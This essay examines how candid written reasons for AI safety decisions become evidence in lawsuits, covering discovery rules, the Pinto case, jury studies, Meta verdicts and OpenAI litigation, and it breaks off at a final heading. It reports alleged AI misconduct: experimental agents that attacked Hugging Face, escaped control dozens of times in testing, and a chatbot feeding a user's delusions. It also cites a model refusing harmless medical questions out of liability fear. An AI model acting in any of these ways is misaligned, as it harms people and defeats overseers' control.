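# Candor and legal exposure in writing down the reasons for AI safety decisions

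## What counts as a written reason for a safety decision, and who can obtain it?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, repeatedly have to decide how much risk to accept. Each has published a safety framework, a set of rules for judging whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it then needs. A framework usually contains capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, above which the company promises stronger protection. The rules leave much to judgment. Someone has to decide whether a new model can be released, or whether its test results fall short of a threshold. Someone may have to accept a weaker safeguard because the planned one is not ready. The company also sometimes amends the framework, which can mean moving a threshold.

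A rationale record is any document that gives the reasons for a safety decision, including the doubts and the options the company rejected. The tidiest form is a decision memo, written for whoever has to sign off. A risk report is longer, covers the test results and often has a public version. Committee minutes tend to show what the members decided more than why. Much of the real reasoning may be in chat threads, where, for example, an engineer asks whether a failed test matters and a manager answers in one line. Some people also keep private notes.

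The date of a record matters at least as much as its form. A contemporaneous record is written before or during the decision, while a post hoc justification is written afterwards and may not give the decision-makers' actual reasons.

### An invented memo

Suppose a developer's safety team writes a three-page memo on whether to raise the company's biological-weapons threshold so that it can release its next model under ordinary safeguards. The company and memo are invented but realistic.

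In the memo, the team estimates a 3 percent chance that, within a year, a model between the old threshold and the new one will give decisive help to a serious attacker. It adds that anything from 1 to 10 percent would not surprise it. The team gives a number because "low risk" can mean one in twenty to one reader and one in ten thousand to another. A number also lets others check the team's estimates later. A single forecast of a rare event proves little, but a few dozen would show whether events the team rates at 3 percent happen about 3 percent of the time.

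One evaluator dissents because she thinks the testers did not try hard enough to draw out what the model can do. She would keep the old threshold until a second round of tests is finished. Because her objection is on file, the executive who decides knows which test to pay for next, and nobody can later assume she agreed.

The document mentions near the end that a competitor plans to release on the 14th and that keeping the old threshold would mean a delay of about six weeks. A later reader arguably needs this sentence most, even though it looks like the one to cut, because without it nobody could tell whether the threshold changed because of the evidence or the schedule.

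Inside the company, the memo's likely readers are the executive, the board and whichever team takes over the threshold next year. A regulator would read it to see whether the company followed its own framework. An outside evaluator would look first at the dissent, and an investor or a journalist would probably look first at the competitor's date. A lawyer for someone injured with the model's help would want the whole memo, to show what the company knew, when it knew it, and what it did about it.

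### How a lawsuit reaches the memo

Suppose a year later an attacker does use the model, and the victims' families sue in a US federal court. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026), govern most of what happens next. State courts have broadly similar rules.

The company's first obligation is to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee litigation, which can be before anyone files suit. Its lawyers normally send staff a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting records. Before litigation is foreseeable, routine deletion is generally lawful unless another law requires the company to keep the records. Destroying or failing to keep evidence after the duty begins is spoliation, a term that the American Association for Justice, an organization of trial lawyers, applies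 to both pending and "reasonably foreseeable" litigation. Under Rule 37, if a party loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and nothing can replace them, the judge may order measures to cure the harm to the other side. Dismissal, default judgment, or an adverse inference (permission or an instruction to assume that the lost records were unfavorable) requires a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the records.

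The duty to preserve evidence can be very broad. In May 2025, in the copyright suit that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise delete, including those users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that compliance would take months of engineering time, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy* (2025). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the *Times* and other news organizations have since asked for sanctions, alleging that the company deleted conversation logs and hid for two years that it had tools to search them. The same duty applies to a safety team's written reasoning, although the logs in this case are customer data.

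Discovery is the stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Rule 26 extends it to any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case, even if it could not be used as evidence at trial. Rule 34 covers writings, recordings, images and data "stored in any medium", so the form of the document hardly matters. The families don't need to know that the memo exists. They can ask for all documents about the decision to raise the threshold, and the company then has to search for them.

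Proportionality limits what a litigant can obtain. Judges weigh the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. In October 2026, a judge gave Apple, which is suing OpenAI over trade secrets, access to testimony from some employees and selected documents, but less than it had asked for, according to AppleInsider's *Apple will get access to select OpenAI documents, judge rules* (2026). This limit protects a company more when a request would require searching ten million chat messages than when it covers a three-page memo directly about the disputed issue.

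The company may withhold some documents. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts. Courts apply several tests to a memo that has both a business and a legal purpose. Work-product protection is separate and covers only material prepared during litigation or in anticipation of it. The law firm McGuireWoods, in its *Attorney-Client Privilege/Work Product Case Summary Database*, describes it as both broader and narrower than privilege. It is broader because anyone can create work product, lawyer or not, and showing it to a friendly third party normally does not forfeit the protection. It is narrower because it requires actual or anticipated litigation, and because an opponent can overcome it by showing substantial need and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. A team that wrote its memo to set a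 threshold would have trouble claiming it as work product.

A company can waive, or lose, privilege when it shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider or defends itself in court by saying that its lawyers approved. Even a successful claim of privilege reveals that the document exists, because a party that withholds a document has to say so and describe it well enough for the other side to contest the claim.

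In depositions, which are sworn interviews before trial, lawyers can ask about what nobody wrote down. By default, each side may take ten depositions of up to seven hours each. The families can also name the company itself as the witness, and under Rule 30 it must then send someone to testify about information "known or reasonably available to the organization". A lawyer can object to a question, but the witness generally still has to answer unless privilege or a court order prevents it.

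The closest example comes from *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she also testified that Altman had "undermined" her. This is one executive's sworn account of a conversation, and the jury did not have to decide whether it was right. But it shows that the reason for a release decision can still come out in court if nobody writes it down.

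### From the other side's lawyers to the public

Giving a document to the other side in a lawsuit does not make it public. The company can ask the judge for a protective order, which restricts who may see confidential material and how they may use it. The judge can grant one for good cause, and in large cases the two sides usually agree on one at the start. The document is harder to keep confidential once a lawyer attaches it to a court filing, because American courts presume that the public may see what judges rely on. A party that wants the filing sealed has to justify sealing it.

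Thousands of pages of evidence in Musk's case became public in January 2026, more than three months before the trial, including parts of the depositions of Altman, Murati and several former board members (Heath, 2026, *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Documents have also been unsealed in the *Times* suit. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes the head of ChatGPT writing that publishers face an "existential threat" from AI products that are "largely substitutive". That is very strong evidence for a plaintiff in a dispute about whether ChatGPT takes the place of newspapers, but it also reads like the frank market assessment a company would want its executives to make.

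The private journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, became public through Musk's lawsuit, even though OpenAI won. The judge quoted parts of it while it was still under seal, in a ruling that refused to end the case before trial, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. On May 4, 2026, the journal was at the center of the trial. The title of Atkins (2026), *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, comes from an entry that Brockman wrote days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Two weeks later, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

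Our invented memo would face few obstacles at this last stage. The rule against hearsay generally does not exclude an employee's statement about her own job when an opponent offers it against her employer. The families could also require the company to admit that the memo is genuine. The memo would matter even more if they sought punitive damages, which punish conduct instead of compensating for harm. Most states allow them only for something worse than carelessness, often the conscious disregard of a known danger, and the 3 percent figure in the memo is evidence of what the company knew. Most civil suits settle before a jury sees any exhibits, but the parties negotiate those settlements after seeing the documents produced in discovery.

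### Narrower disclosure in Europe

An English court could well obtain the memo too. Under standard disclosure, a party must list the documents it relies on and those that damage its own case or support the other side's. English litigation is more limited in other respects. Pre-trial depositions are rare, judges tie disclosure more closely to the issues in dispute, and a party may generally use the other side's documents only for that case until someone reads them out or refers to them at a public hearing. Punitive damages, known in England as exemplary damages, are exceptional.

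In Germany, France and most of continental Europe, each side mainly proves its case with its own documents. A judge can order the other side to produce a particular document, but the person asking usually has to identify it, which is hard to do with a memo nobody outside the company has heard of. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive narrows the gap with America for products, including software, that come onto the market after December 9, 2026. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. A defendant that fails to comply faces a presumption that its product was defective. A US federal statute also lets parties to foreign proceedings ask an American court for documents from a company in its district, and several of the largest AI developers are in California.

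### Ways out without a lawsuit

A regulator can demand documents while it is still investigating. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over a July 2026 incident in which the company's experimental AI agents attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. It also repeats OpenAI's statement to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. So the state is using both the disclosure and the alleged withholding against the company. Some laws also require developers to report certain safety information without a demand.

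Delaware, where many American technology companies are incorporated, also lets stockholders with a proper purpose inspect a corporation's books and records. Since amendments in 2025, this right has mainly covered formal documents such as board minutes and materials given to directors for their meetings. A stockholder could probably obtain the memo if it went to the board, but probably not the chat thread behind it.

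Employees can take documents outside the company. Federal law protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law, and California adds protection for certain staff of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Leaks to the press have less legal protection but still happen, and once a reporter has the text, a protective order or claim of privilege does little to contain it. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on internal Slack messages. Those messages concerned the company's politics rather than the safety of a model, but a discussion of a safety threshold could be stored on the same system.

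If the developer sent a copy of its memo to an outside evaluator or a business partner, a litigant can also subpoena that organization for the copy, even though nobody has sued the organization.

### What an opponent would quote

It is hard to say how often any of this will happen to a threshold memo, because the AI company papers described here are mostly about copyright, money and control of OpenAI. Only Murati's testimony and the California complaint bear directly on safety decisions. Even so, a safety team can see the difficulty. The passages that made the memo worth writing are the ones the families' lawyer would use. The lawyer would put the 3 percent on a screen and ask who had agreed to run that risk, then use the dissent to show that someone inside had warned them and the competitor's date to supply a motive.

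If an opponent quoted only part of the memo, the federal rules of evidence would let the company insist that the jury also see any other parts that fairness requires. A jury might think well of a team that argued the matter through. But the memo's writer has to choose her words long before she knows who will read them. She could write instead that the team "reviewed the relevant considerations and judged the risk acceptable". That sentence would be much less useful to an opponent, but also to the executive who has to decide on the threshold.

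## How can a candid record hurt, or help, a company in court?

The families suing over the invented memo can already prove that the attack happened, but they need the company's files to prove what its people knew beforehand. How much that proof helps them depends on the kind of claim they bring.

### What knowledge adds to each claim

To win on negligence, the families have to show that the company took less care than a reasonable developer would have. Jurors consider how likely the harm was, how bad it could be and what a precaution would have cost, given what the company knew or should have known at the time. A developer can therefore be liable for a risk it never looked for. But the memo makes the company's knowledge easier to prove, because the families can read the 3 percent figure to the jury. Otherwise they would need an expert to testify that any competent developer would have foreseen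 the attack, and the company would hire an expert who disagrees.

Failure-to-warn claims work similarly. A manufacturer generally must warn about serious risks that it knew of or could reasonably have discovered, and a document describing the risk shows that it knew.

A plaintiff claiming deception needs a second document that conflicts with the memo. Suppose a week after the memo, the company announced that its model gave attackers "no meaningful help". A lawyer could use the two documents to argue that the company told the public something it didn't believe. Fraud generally requires a knowing or reckless falsehood. Many state consumer-protection laws require less, although the size of the penalty may still depend on whether the company acted willfully.

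Punitive damages depend above all on what the defendant knew. In California, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in the conduct or approved it. An evaluator's worry therefore proves little about the company if it never left her team, but a memo describing that worry and signed by an executive shows that someone at the required level knew about it.

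Some product claims don't require proof that the company knew of the risk. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product no matter how careful it was, so the record matters mainly for punitive damages. American courts are still working out how far this rule applies to AI models.

### The memo as a defense exhibit

The company might want the jury to see the memo too. The legal standard is reasonable care, and a developer can meet it and still be wrong. A memo showing that the team estimated the risk, heard out a dissenter and paid for a second round of tests is good evidence against a charge of carelessness, and even better evidence against a charge of conscious disregard. The record also protects the executive from hindsight, because after an attack people remember the danger as more obvious than it was.

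The memo helps the company only if someone responds to the dissent it records. If the executive approved the new threshold and nobody replied to the dissent, the company would probably be better off in court without the memo. Adding two lines on what the executive did about the objection, and why, could change how the whole document reads.

The rules of evidence also favor the company's opponent. The hearsay rule hardly hinders the families, but it does hinder a company that offers its own memo to prove that the contents are true. The usual way around it is the exception for business records. The company has to show that someone with knowledge made the record at or near the time, and that the business regularly made such records. A developer that writes a memo for every threshold decision therefore has a better chance of using one than a developer that wrote a single memo when it was worried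 about a decision. The company can also offer the memo for a narrower purpose, to show what information the decision-makers had.

### What the Pinto case was about

The most cited case on this subject is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in 1981. In May 1972, a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld that amount.

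The evidence of Ford's knowledge was strong. Ford had crash-tested prototypes and production cars, and at 21 miles per hour the fuel tanks punctured and leaked. The court listed fixes with their prices, such as a shield for the tank at $2.35 and a smoother axle housing at $2.10. For $15.30 a car, Ford could have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour with a car the size of the one that hit the Pinto. Engineers had sent the test results through the chain of command to the executives who approved production. At a review meeting in April 1971, those present discussed a report on how much Ford would save by delaying even minimal fixes. Harley Copp, who had run the crash-test program, testified that top management knew of the danger and went ahead to save money.

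By most accounts, the Grimshaw jury never saw the Ford memo that is popularly blamed for its verdict. In the popular story, the jury punished Ford because the memo showed the company had calculated that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than spending $11 a car. Two Ford engineers wrote the memo in 1973 for the federal car-safety regulator, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks when cars roll over. They estimated that an $11 change to 12.5 million cars and light trucks would cost $137 million and bring benefits of $49.5 million, mostly from preventing 180 deaths, which they valued at $200,000 each, using the regulator's own figure. The estimate covered rollovers in a year's vehicles from all manufacturers. The Grays' car was hit from behind, and it burned before 1973.

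The legend persists even in scholarship. MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a comment on research about this kind of analysis, repeats the eleven-dollar story as Ford's reason for not changing the Pinto. The story has some basis, because the appeal court that upheld the punitive award did fault Ford for balancing lives against profits, but the court was referring to the tests of the Pinto itself and the delayed fixes.

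For an AI developer, the real case is less frightening than the legend because Ford lost for knowing about a cheap fix and not making it, and the jury had much more evidence than one callous page. But the papers that hurt Ford were ordinary engineering reports of the kind any careful company produces, which is more frightening than the legend. Gray's heirs also won about $560,000 on strict liability alone, without having to prove that Ford knew anything.

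### Would jurors punish a company for doing the analysis?

The economist W. Kip Viscusi suspected that jurors punish companies for weighing safety against cost, even when they do it well. To test this, he surveyed almost 500 people eligible for jury duty (Viscusi 2000, *Corporate Risk Analysis*). Each considered a car accident, in versions that differed in whether the manufacturer had analyzed the risk beforehand and what kind of analysis it had done, so he could compare the penalties different groups imposed for similar conduct.

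Mock jurors awarded punitive damages more often against companies that had analyzed whether a safety measure was worth its cost. Following the method that government agencies use did not help. Such an analysis has to put a value on preventing a death, and a higher value justifies spending more on safety. Yet *Corporate Risk Analysis* found that companies that used a higher value received larger penalties. The jurors seem to have used the value as a starting point for working out how large an award would hurt the company. A manufacturer that valued a life at $4 million would therefore spend more on safety than one that used $1 million, but could expect to pay more in damages.

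Viscusi argued that the law should produce the opposite result. He thinks a sound analysis showing that an improvement would cost more than it is worth should defeat claims for both negligence and punitive damages. As an example of what happens instead, he cited a suit against Chrysler over the death of a six-year-old boy who was thrown from a minivan when its rear door opened in a crash. A stronger latch would have cost 50 cents a vehicle plus $100,000 for tooling. Viscusi thought jurors would compare the 50 cents with the child's death and forget how unlikely such an accident was. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. He also cited a 1999 award of $4.8 billion against General Motors over a fuel-tank fire. The plaintiffs relied on a 1973 memo in which an engineer estimated that deaths in such fires cost GM about $2.40 for each of its vehicles on the road.

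Neither company paid those sums. The trial judge soon cut the GM award to about $1.1 billion, and in 2001 a federal appeals court threw out the punitive award against Chrysler for lack of evidence. This seriously limits what mock juries can show, because judges can reduce or overturn an award before anyone pays it. Viscusi later found, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, that state judges made fewer errors about risk and damages than his mock jurors did.

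Survey respondents also differ from a jury that has spent weeks with the evidence and must agree on a verdict. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, found that mock jurors still punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the size of the award varied with how the economic analysis was presented at trial, so a good defense lawyer might make a difference. Other scholars doubted the whole approach. Vidmar, in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, accused a 2002 book of such experiments, co-written by Viscusi, of "Avoidance, Error and Overreaching". In 2008 the US Supreme Court declined to rely on this research when it reviewed punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, because Exxon had paid for some of it.

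The experiments still deserve some weight, since trial lawyers clearly believe in the effect they found. It is less clear how well they apply to the invented memo. Viscusi tested how mock jurors reacted to companies that put a price on safety. No mock juror in these studies had to react to a safety team that estimated the probability of an attack and recorded a disagreement, as the team in the memo did. The memo's sentence about a six-week delay is the closest it comes to Chrysler's 50 cents.

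### The verdicts against Meta

In March 2026, two juries decided within two days of each other that Meta had known about dangers to young users. The Los Angeles case concerned a 20-year-old woman, Kaley, who said Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. Her lawyers showed the jury internal documents in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and other executives discussed the company's plans, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Jurors found by ten votes to two that Meta and YouTube knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users, as ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) reported. They awarded $6 million in damages, half of them punitive.

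The day before, a jury in Santa Fe had ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $375 million in civil penalties. The jurors concluded that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and had hidden what it had learned about the sexual exploitation of minors on its services, according to CBS News' *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M* (2026). In August, the judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million, the sum in the title, mostly to pay for treating young people.

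It is hard to say how much of this was due to internal records. Kaley's lawyers said that evidence of what the companies knew had swayed the jury, but they had an interest in saying so because thousands of similar cases were waiting. One juror gave reporters a different reason, according to The Standard. She said Zuckerberg had changed his testimony "back and forth" and the jurors didn't like it. In New Mexico, state investigators had also gone undercover on Meta's platforms, so the state did not have to rely on the company's files.

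After the trial judge refused a new trial in June, both companies filed notices of appeal against the Los Angeles verdict in July and will file their arguments later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). They will probably rely on Section 230, a federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. In the Harvard Gazette's *Social media firms lost two bellwether cases, but future remains unclear*, Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen said they might also argue that the judge admitted evidence she should have excluded. Meta said in March that it would also appeal the New Mexico verdict.

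A separate New Mexico case shows how expensive a deception claim can become. A jury found that Meta had willfully misled Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech 43,899,720 times. At up to $5,000 per violation, the total came to $219 billion. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reported that the judge reduced it to $25 billion in October, which is still more than four thousand times the Los Angeles award. The sum was so large because of the number of violations, so a developer has as much reason to worry about its public statements as about its private memos.

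### What the AI cases have shown so far

No jury has yet decided a case on an AI developer's written reasons for a safety decision. The closest to a full test of internal records is *Musk v. Altman*, which was not about safety. In January 2026, the judge let Musk's fraud allegations go to trial and pointed to internal communications from 2017 involving Brockman, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. MLex (2026) reported that claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment also went forward.

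Brockman's private notes and messages helped Musk get to trial, but Musk lost because he had sued too late, and the jury never had to decide whether the journal proved a fraud. OpenAI paid no damages, but it had to pay for a trial, and its president had to explain his journal in public. A company deciding what to write down can easily overlook these burdens, because they fall even on a company that wins.

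Almost everything in the lawsuits over deaths and injuries linked to chatbots is still an allegation. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that plaintiffs had filed more than 30 suits against OpenAI and other AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms before a new group of cases in September 2026. Most of the earlier suits concern ChatGPT.

One early ruling bears directly on safety records. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in 2025, and both estates say that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. They have sued OpenAI separately, in federal and state court, for claims including failure to warn and defective design, Courthouse News reported. Federal judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss the federal case or pause it while the state case went ahead. One of his reasons, according to the Daily Journal, was that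 failure to warn depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others.

If other judges take the same view, the details of a record will matter a great deal. A memo about users who talk of suicide would not by itself show that the company foresaw a killing. A vague memo about "risks to vulnerable users" might be easier to use as evidence that the company foresaw both. Lawyers often advise staff to be vague, but here that could hurt the company's defense.

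The suits over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, come closest to the invented case. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI has said that it banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that she opened another. It has also said that it considered telling the police about her but did not, according to the Associated Press (2026). Altman later apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

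The plaintiffs allege much more. Courthouse News reported that one family's suit claims about a dozen employees saw an imminent risk and suggested contacting the Canadian police, but the company's leaders turned them down. Thirty further complaints, filed in September, allege that OpenAI's public-relations side overruled its investigators. Bond quotes one alleging that Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, or someone under him made the decision. But it alleges this "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for something they suspect but cannot yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision and denied that public relations played any part.

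Discovery may show who is right, and here a candid record could help the company. If Kwon's account is accurate, the best evidence for it would be a note from June 2025 recording who decided not to call the police, by what standard and for what reasons. Without such a note, the jury will have to choose between witnesses. The note would also show that the company had seen a danger, which would hurt its defense. But OpenAI has already admitted that it considered a referral, so the note would do little further harm on that point and could defeat the most damaging allegation.

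On December 3, 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, the judge in these cases, ordered Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT unsealed. They contain none of OpenAI's internal discussions. OpenAI had asked to keep the logs secret, but Corley found that it had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's right of access, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She set the release for December 8 and withheld only narrow parts, chiefly the exchanges about making explosives and other weapons. She called a blanket request for sealing "particularly inappropriate" when the press had already published much of the material.

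The logs could show what the chatbot told the shooter and what was available to OpenAI's reviewers, but not why the company decided as it did. Still, if a lawyer attaches a safety memo to a similar motion, OpenAI will probably have to justify sealing each line.

### Can one email make a company safer?

In *The 6D effect*, a 2023 post, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued that a single written warning can make a company much more cautious. The name stands for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers". Once an employee has emailed about a risk, the company can no longer plausibly deny that it knew, and ignoring the risk becomes more expensive. Casper accepts that companies steer staff away from writing about danger for the same reason. He advises employees to insist on putting such discussions in writing, and says that AI companies should have explicit policies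 for documenting them.

His examples are weaker than his argument. In the first, Grimshaw, he writes that Ford was liable because its leaders ignored warnings. That is roughly right about the punitive damages, but the Gray family's verdict did not depend on warnings. His second example is the 2023 settlement over the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London, but a settlement contains no finding by a court. Residents had also published their fears about fire safety on a blog months before the fire, so nobody needed discovery to learn of those fears.

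The third example, *Hardwick v. 3M*, was a class action over the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS. Casper wrongly writes that it ended in a ruling against 3M because the company had known of the risks since the 1970s. Kevin Hardwick, a firefighter with traces of the chemicals in his blood, sued 3M and other manufacturers in 2018, and in 2022 a trial judge let him represent a very large class. In November 2023, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ordered the case dismissed because Hardwick could not show which companies had made the chemicals in his body, and its decision did not depend on what 3M knew. 3M agreed in 2023 to pay American water suppliers more than $10 billion in other PFAS litigation, but that was also a settlement.

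The mechanism could work even with bad examples, but a more basic objection is that many warnings are guesses. An engineer who speculates by email about a part of the system she doesn't work on may be mistaken, and the company may have to spend a great deal on lawyers to prove it. If everyone followed Casper's advice without judgment, the record would contain a few good warnings and hundreds of bad ones, and an opponent could quote any of them.

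Some warnings also lead to precautions that are not worth having. Suppose an engineer at a train manufacturer notes in an email that drivers can sound the horn more softly than the regulations require. The company could explain that drivers do this out of consideration for people who live by the line. But it may find it simpler to make every horn loud all the time, so that no lawyer has to explain the email. This would disturb the neighbors' sleep without making anyone safer. Similarly, an AI company could respond to one worried internal message by having its model refuse harmless medical questions.

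A third reply is that testimony can replace a written record. Anyone brave enough to write the email could later tell a court that she warned her boss. In the Ford case, Copp testified about conversations from 1968 or 1969 in which two engineers had complained that management would not change the design if it cost money. Murati's testimony about the safety board at OpenAI is a recent parallel. But a witness has to remember and be willing to talk, and the other side will attack her motives. Ford fought to keep Copp off the stand and objected to his telling the jury why the company had dismissed him. An email is dated and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. It also reaches the decision-makers in time to change their minds, which matters more for safety than anything it might prove afterwards.

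### When does writing it down pay?

Casper and a cautious company lawyer can both be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to have its team write a candid memo before a release. Without the memo, there is a 1 percent chance of serious harm, for which the company would pay $300 million, so its expected cost is $3 million.

Writing the memo makes the team think harder and fix something, which lowers the chance of harm to 0.8 percent. But if harm does occur, there is a 60 percent chance that the memo leads a jury to add punitive damages, raising the bill to $500 million, and a 40 percent chance that the bill stays at $300 million. The average bill when harm occurs is therefore $420 million.

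| | Chance of harm | Average bill if harm occurs | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memo | 1% | $300 million | $3.00 million |
| Candid memo | 0.8% | $420 million | $3.36 million |

The memo cuts the risk by a fifth but still costs the company $360,000 more than not writing it. If $300 million is also a fair measure of the harm, the memo prevents $600,000 of expected harm. The public should therefore want the memo written, even though writing it is against the company's financial interest.

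Once the memo exists, however, Casper's 6D effect appears. Suppose a further safeguard would halve the remaining risk, from 0.8 to 0.4 percent. A company that knew of the risk but had nothing in writing would pay up to $1.2 million for the safeguard (0.4 percent of $300 million). With the memo on file, it would pay up to $1.68 million. The warning makes the company more careful, but a company that expects this has a reason to discourage the warning, so the 6D effect is strongest where employees can write without asking permission.

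The result depends on guessed figures that nobody has measured. If the chance that the memo raises the bill were below 37.5 percent instead of 60, writing it would have a lower expected cost than writing nothing. The example also leaves out the memo's value as a defense exhibit. Suppose that in half of the cases where the memo didn't raise the bill, it persuaded the jury that the company had been careful, and the bill fell to $150 million. The expected cost of writing the memo would drop to $3.12 million, still slightly more than the expected cost of writing nothing.

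Writing the memo also saves money if having no record raises the bill above $336 million, because 1 percent of that equals the cost with the memo. That is only 12 percent more than the $300 million in the example, and a jury might add that much if it heard that a company had raised a biological-weapons threshold and could produce no written reason. Viscusi's mock jurors raise some doubt about this, because they were easier on the company that had done no analysis. In a real trial, though, the families' lawyer would call a witness to say that any careful developer would have done an analysis.

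## Does fear of exposure change what people write?

On the invented figures, the developer would save $360,000 by not writing its memo. Hardly anyone does that calculation before messaging a colleague, but lawyers, officials and executives often claim that people write less frankly when they expect an outsider to read it. This is usually called a chilling effect, in which people hold back from doing something lawful because they fear the consequences.

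Chilling effects are hard to study because nobody can count the documents that people decided not to write. The best evidence comes from outside AI, from lawyers who admit to keeping findings off paper and from a committee whose members suddenly learned that the public would be able to read what they said.

### Lawyers who ask for no report

When hackers break into a company's network, the company usually brings in investigators to find out how they got in and how to keep others out. Often it calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires and directs the investigators, partly in the hope that privilege or work-product protection will cover their findings.

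In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) examined how fear of legal exposure affects what people in cybersecurity write down. Between 2020 and 2022 they conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others in the field. They took notes instead of recording the interviews because early conversations showed that recording would make people uncomfortable or cause them to drop out. This reluctance is itself a small piece of evidence that fear of exposure affects what people will say on the record.

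None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

Lawyers who did want a report took care over its wording. One told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want a report to say that a particular server was vulnerable. Recommendations worried them even more. One lawyer imagined a client following three of a report's nine recommendations, then suffering a second breach that one of the other six would have stopped.

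Lawyers were more willing to commission a report on a breach when the company's security had been good or the breach had harmed nobody. Some preferred to have nothing in writing if the findings were very bad, so the companies with the most to learn from a breach were the least likely to have a written account of it.

The investigators described what those companies lost by not getting a written report. Investigators can't give some advice by word of mouth, such as a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block. When staff leave, their successors can't check whether anyone carried out the recommendations. The head of a computer department has no report to show the finance director when asking for money for better defenses. Investigators said that lawyers who summarized the findings themselves often made mistakes. Without a final report, the investigators also more easily overlooked gaps and contradictions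 in their own work.

Investigators earn money from reports and the work that follows, so they have a reason to think reports are valuable. Several lawyers complained that the recommendations were often boilerplate or sales material. But lawyers have an interest too, since the promise of confidentiality is one reason clients call them first. Nobody in the study compared later breaches at companies with and without a report. The claim that companies failed to learn therefore rests on the investigators' judgment, although some of the lawyers shared it.

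The timing of the change is better evidence that fear of litigation caused it. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its investigators' report on a breach. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that about 75 percent of cases had produced a written report before that ruling, and that at least 75 percent now produced none. Another had not received a report since. Both accounts are recollections rather than counts, but lack of time would not explain why lawyers changed their practice after a court decision.

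### Why interviews cannot show how common it is

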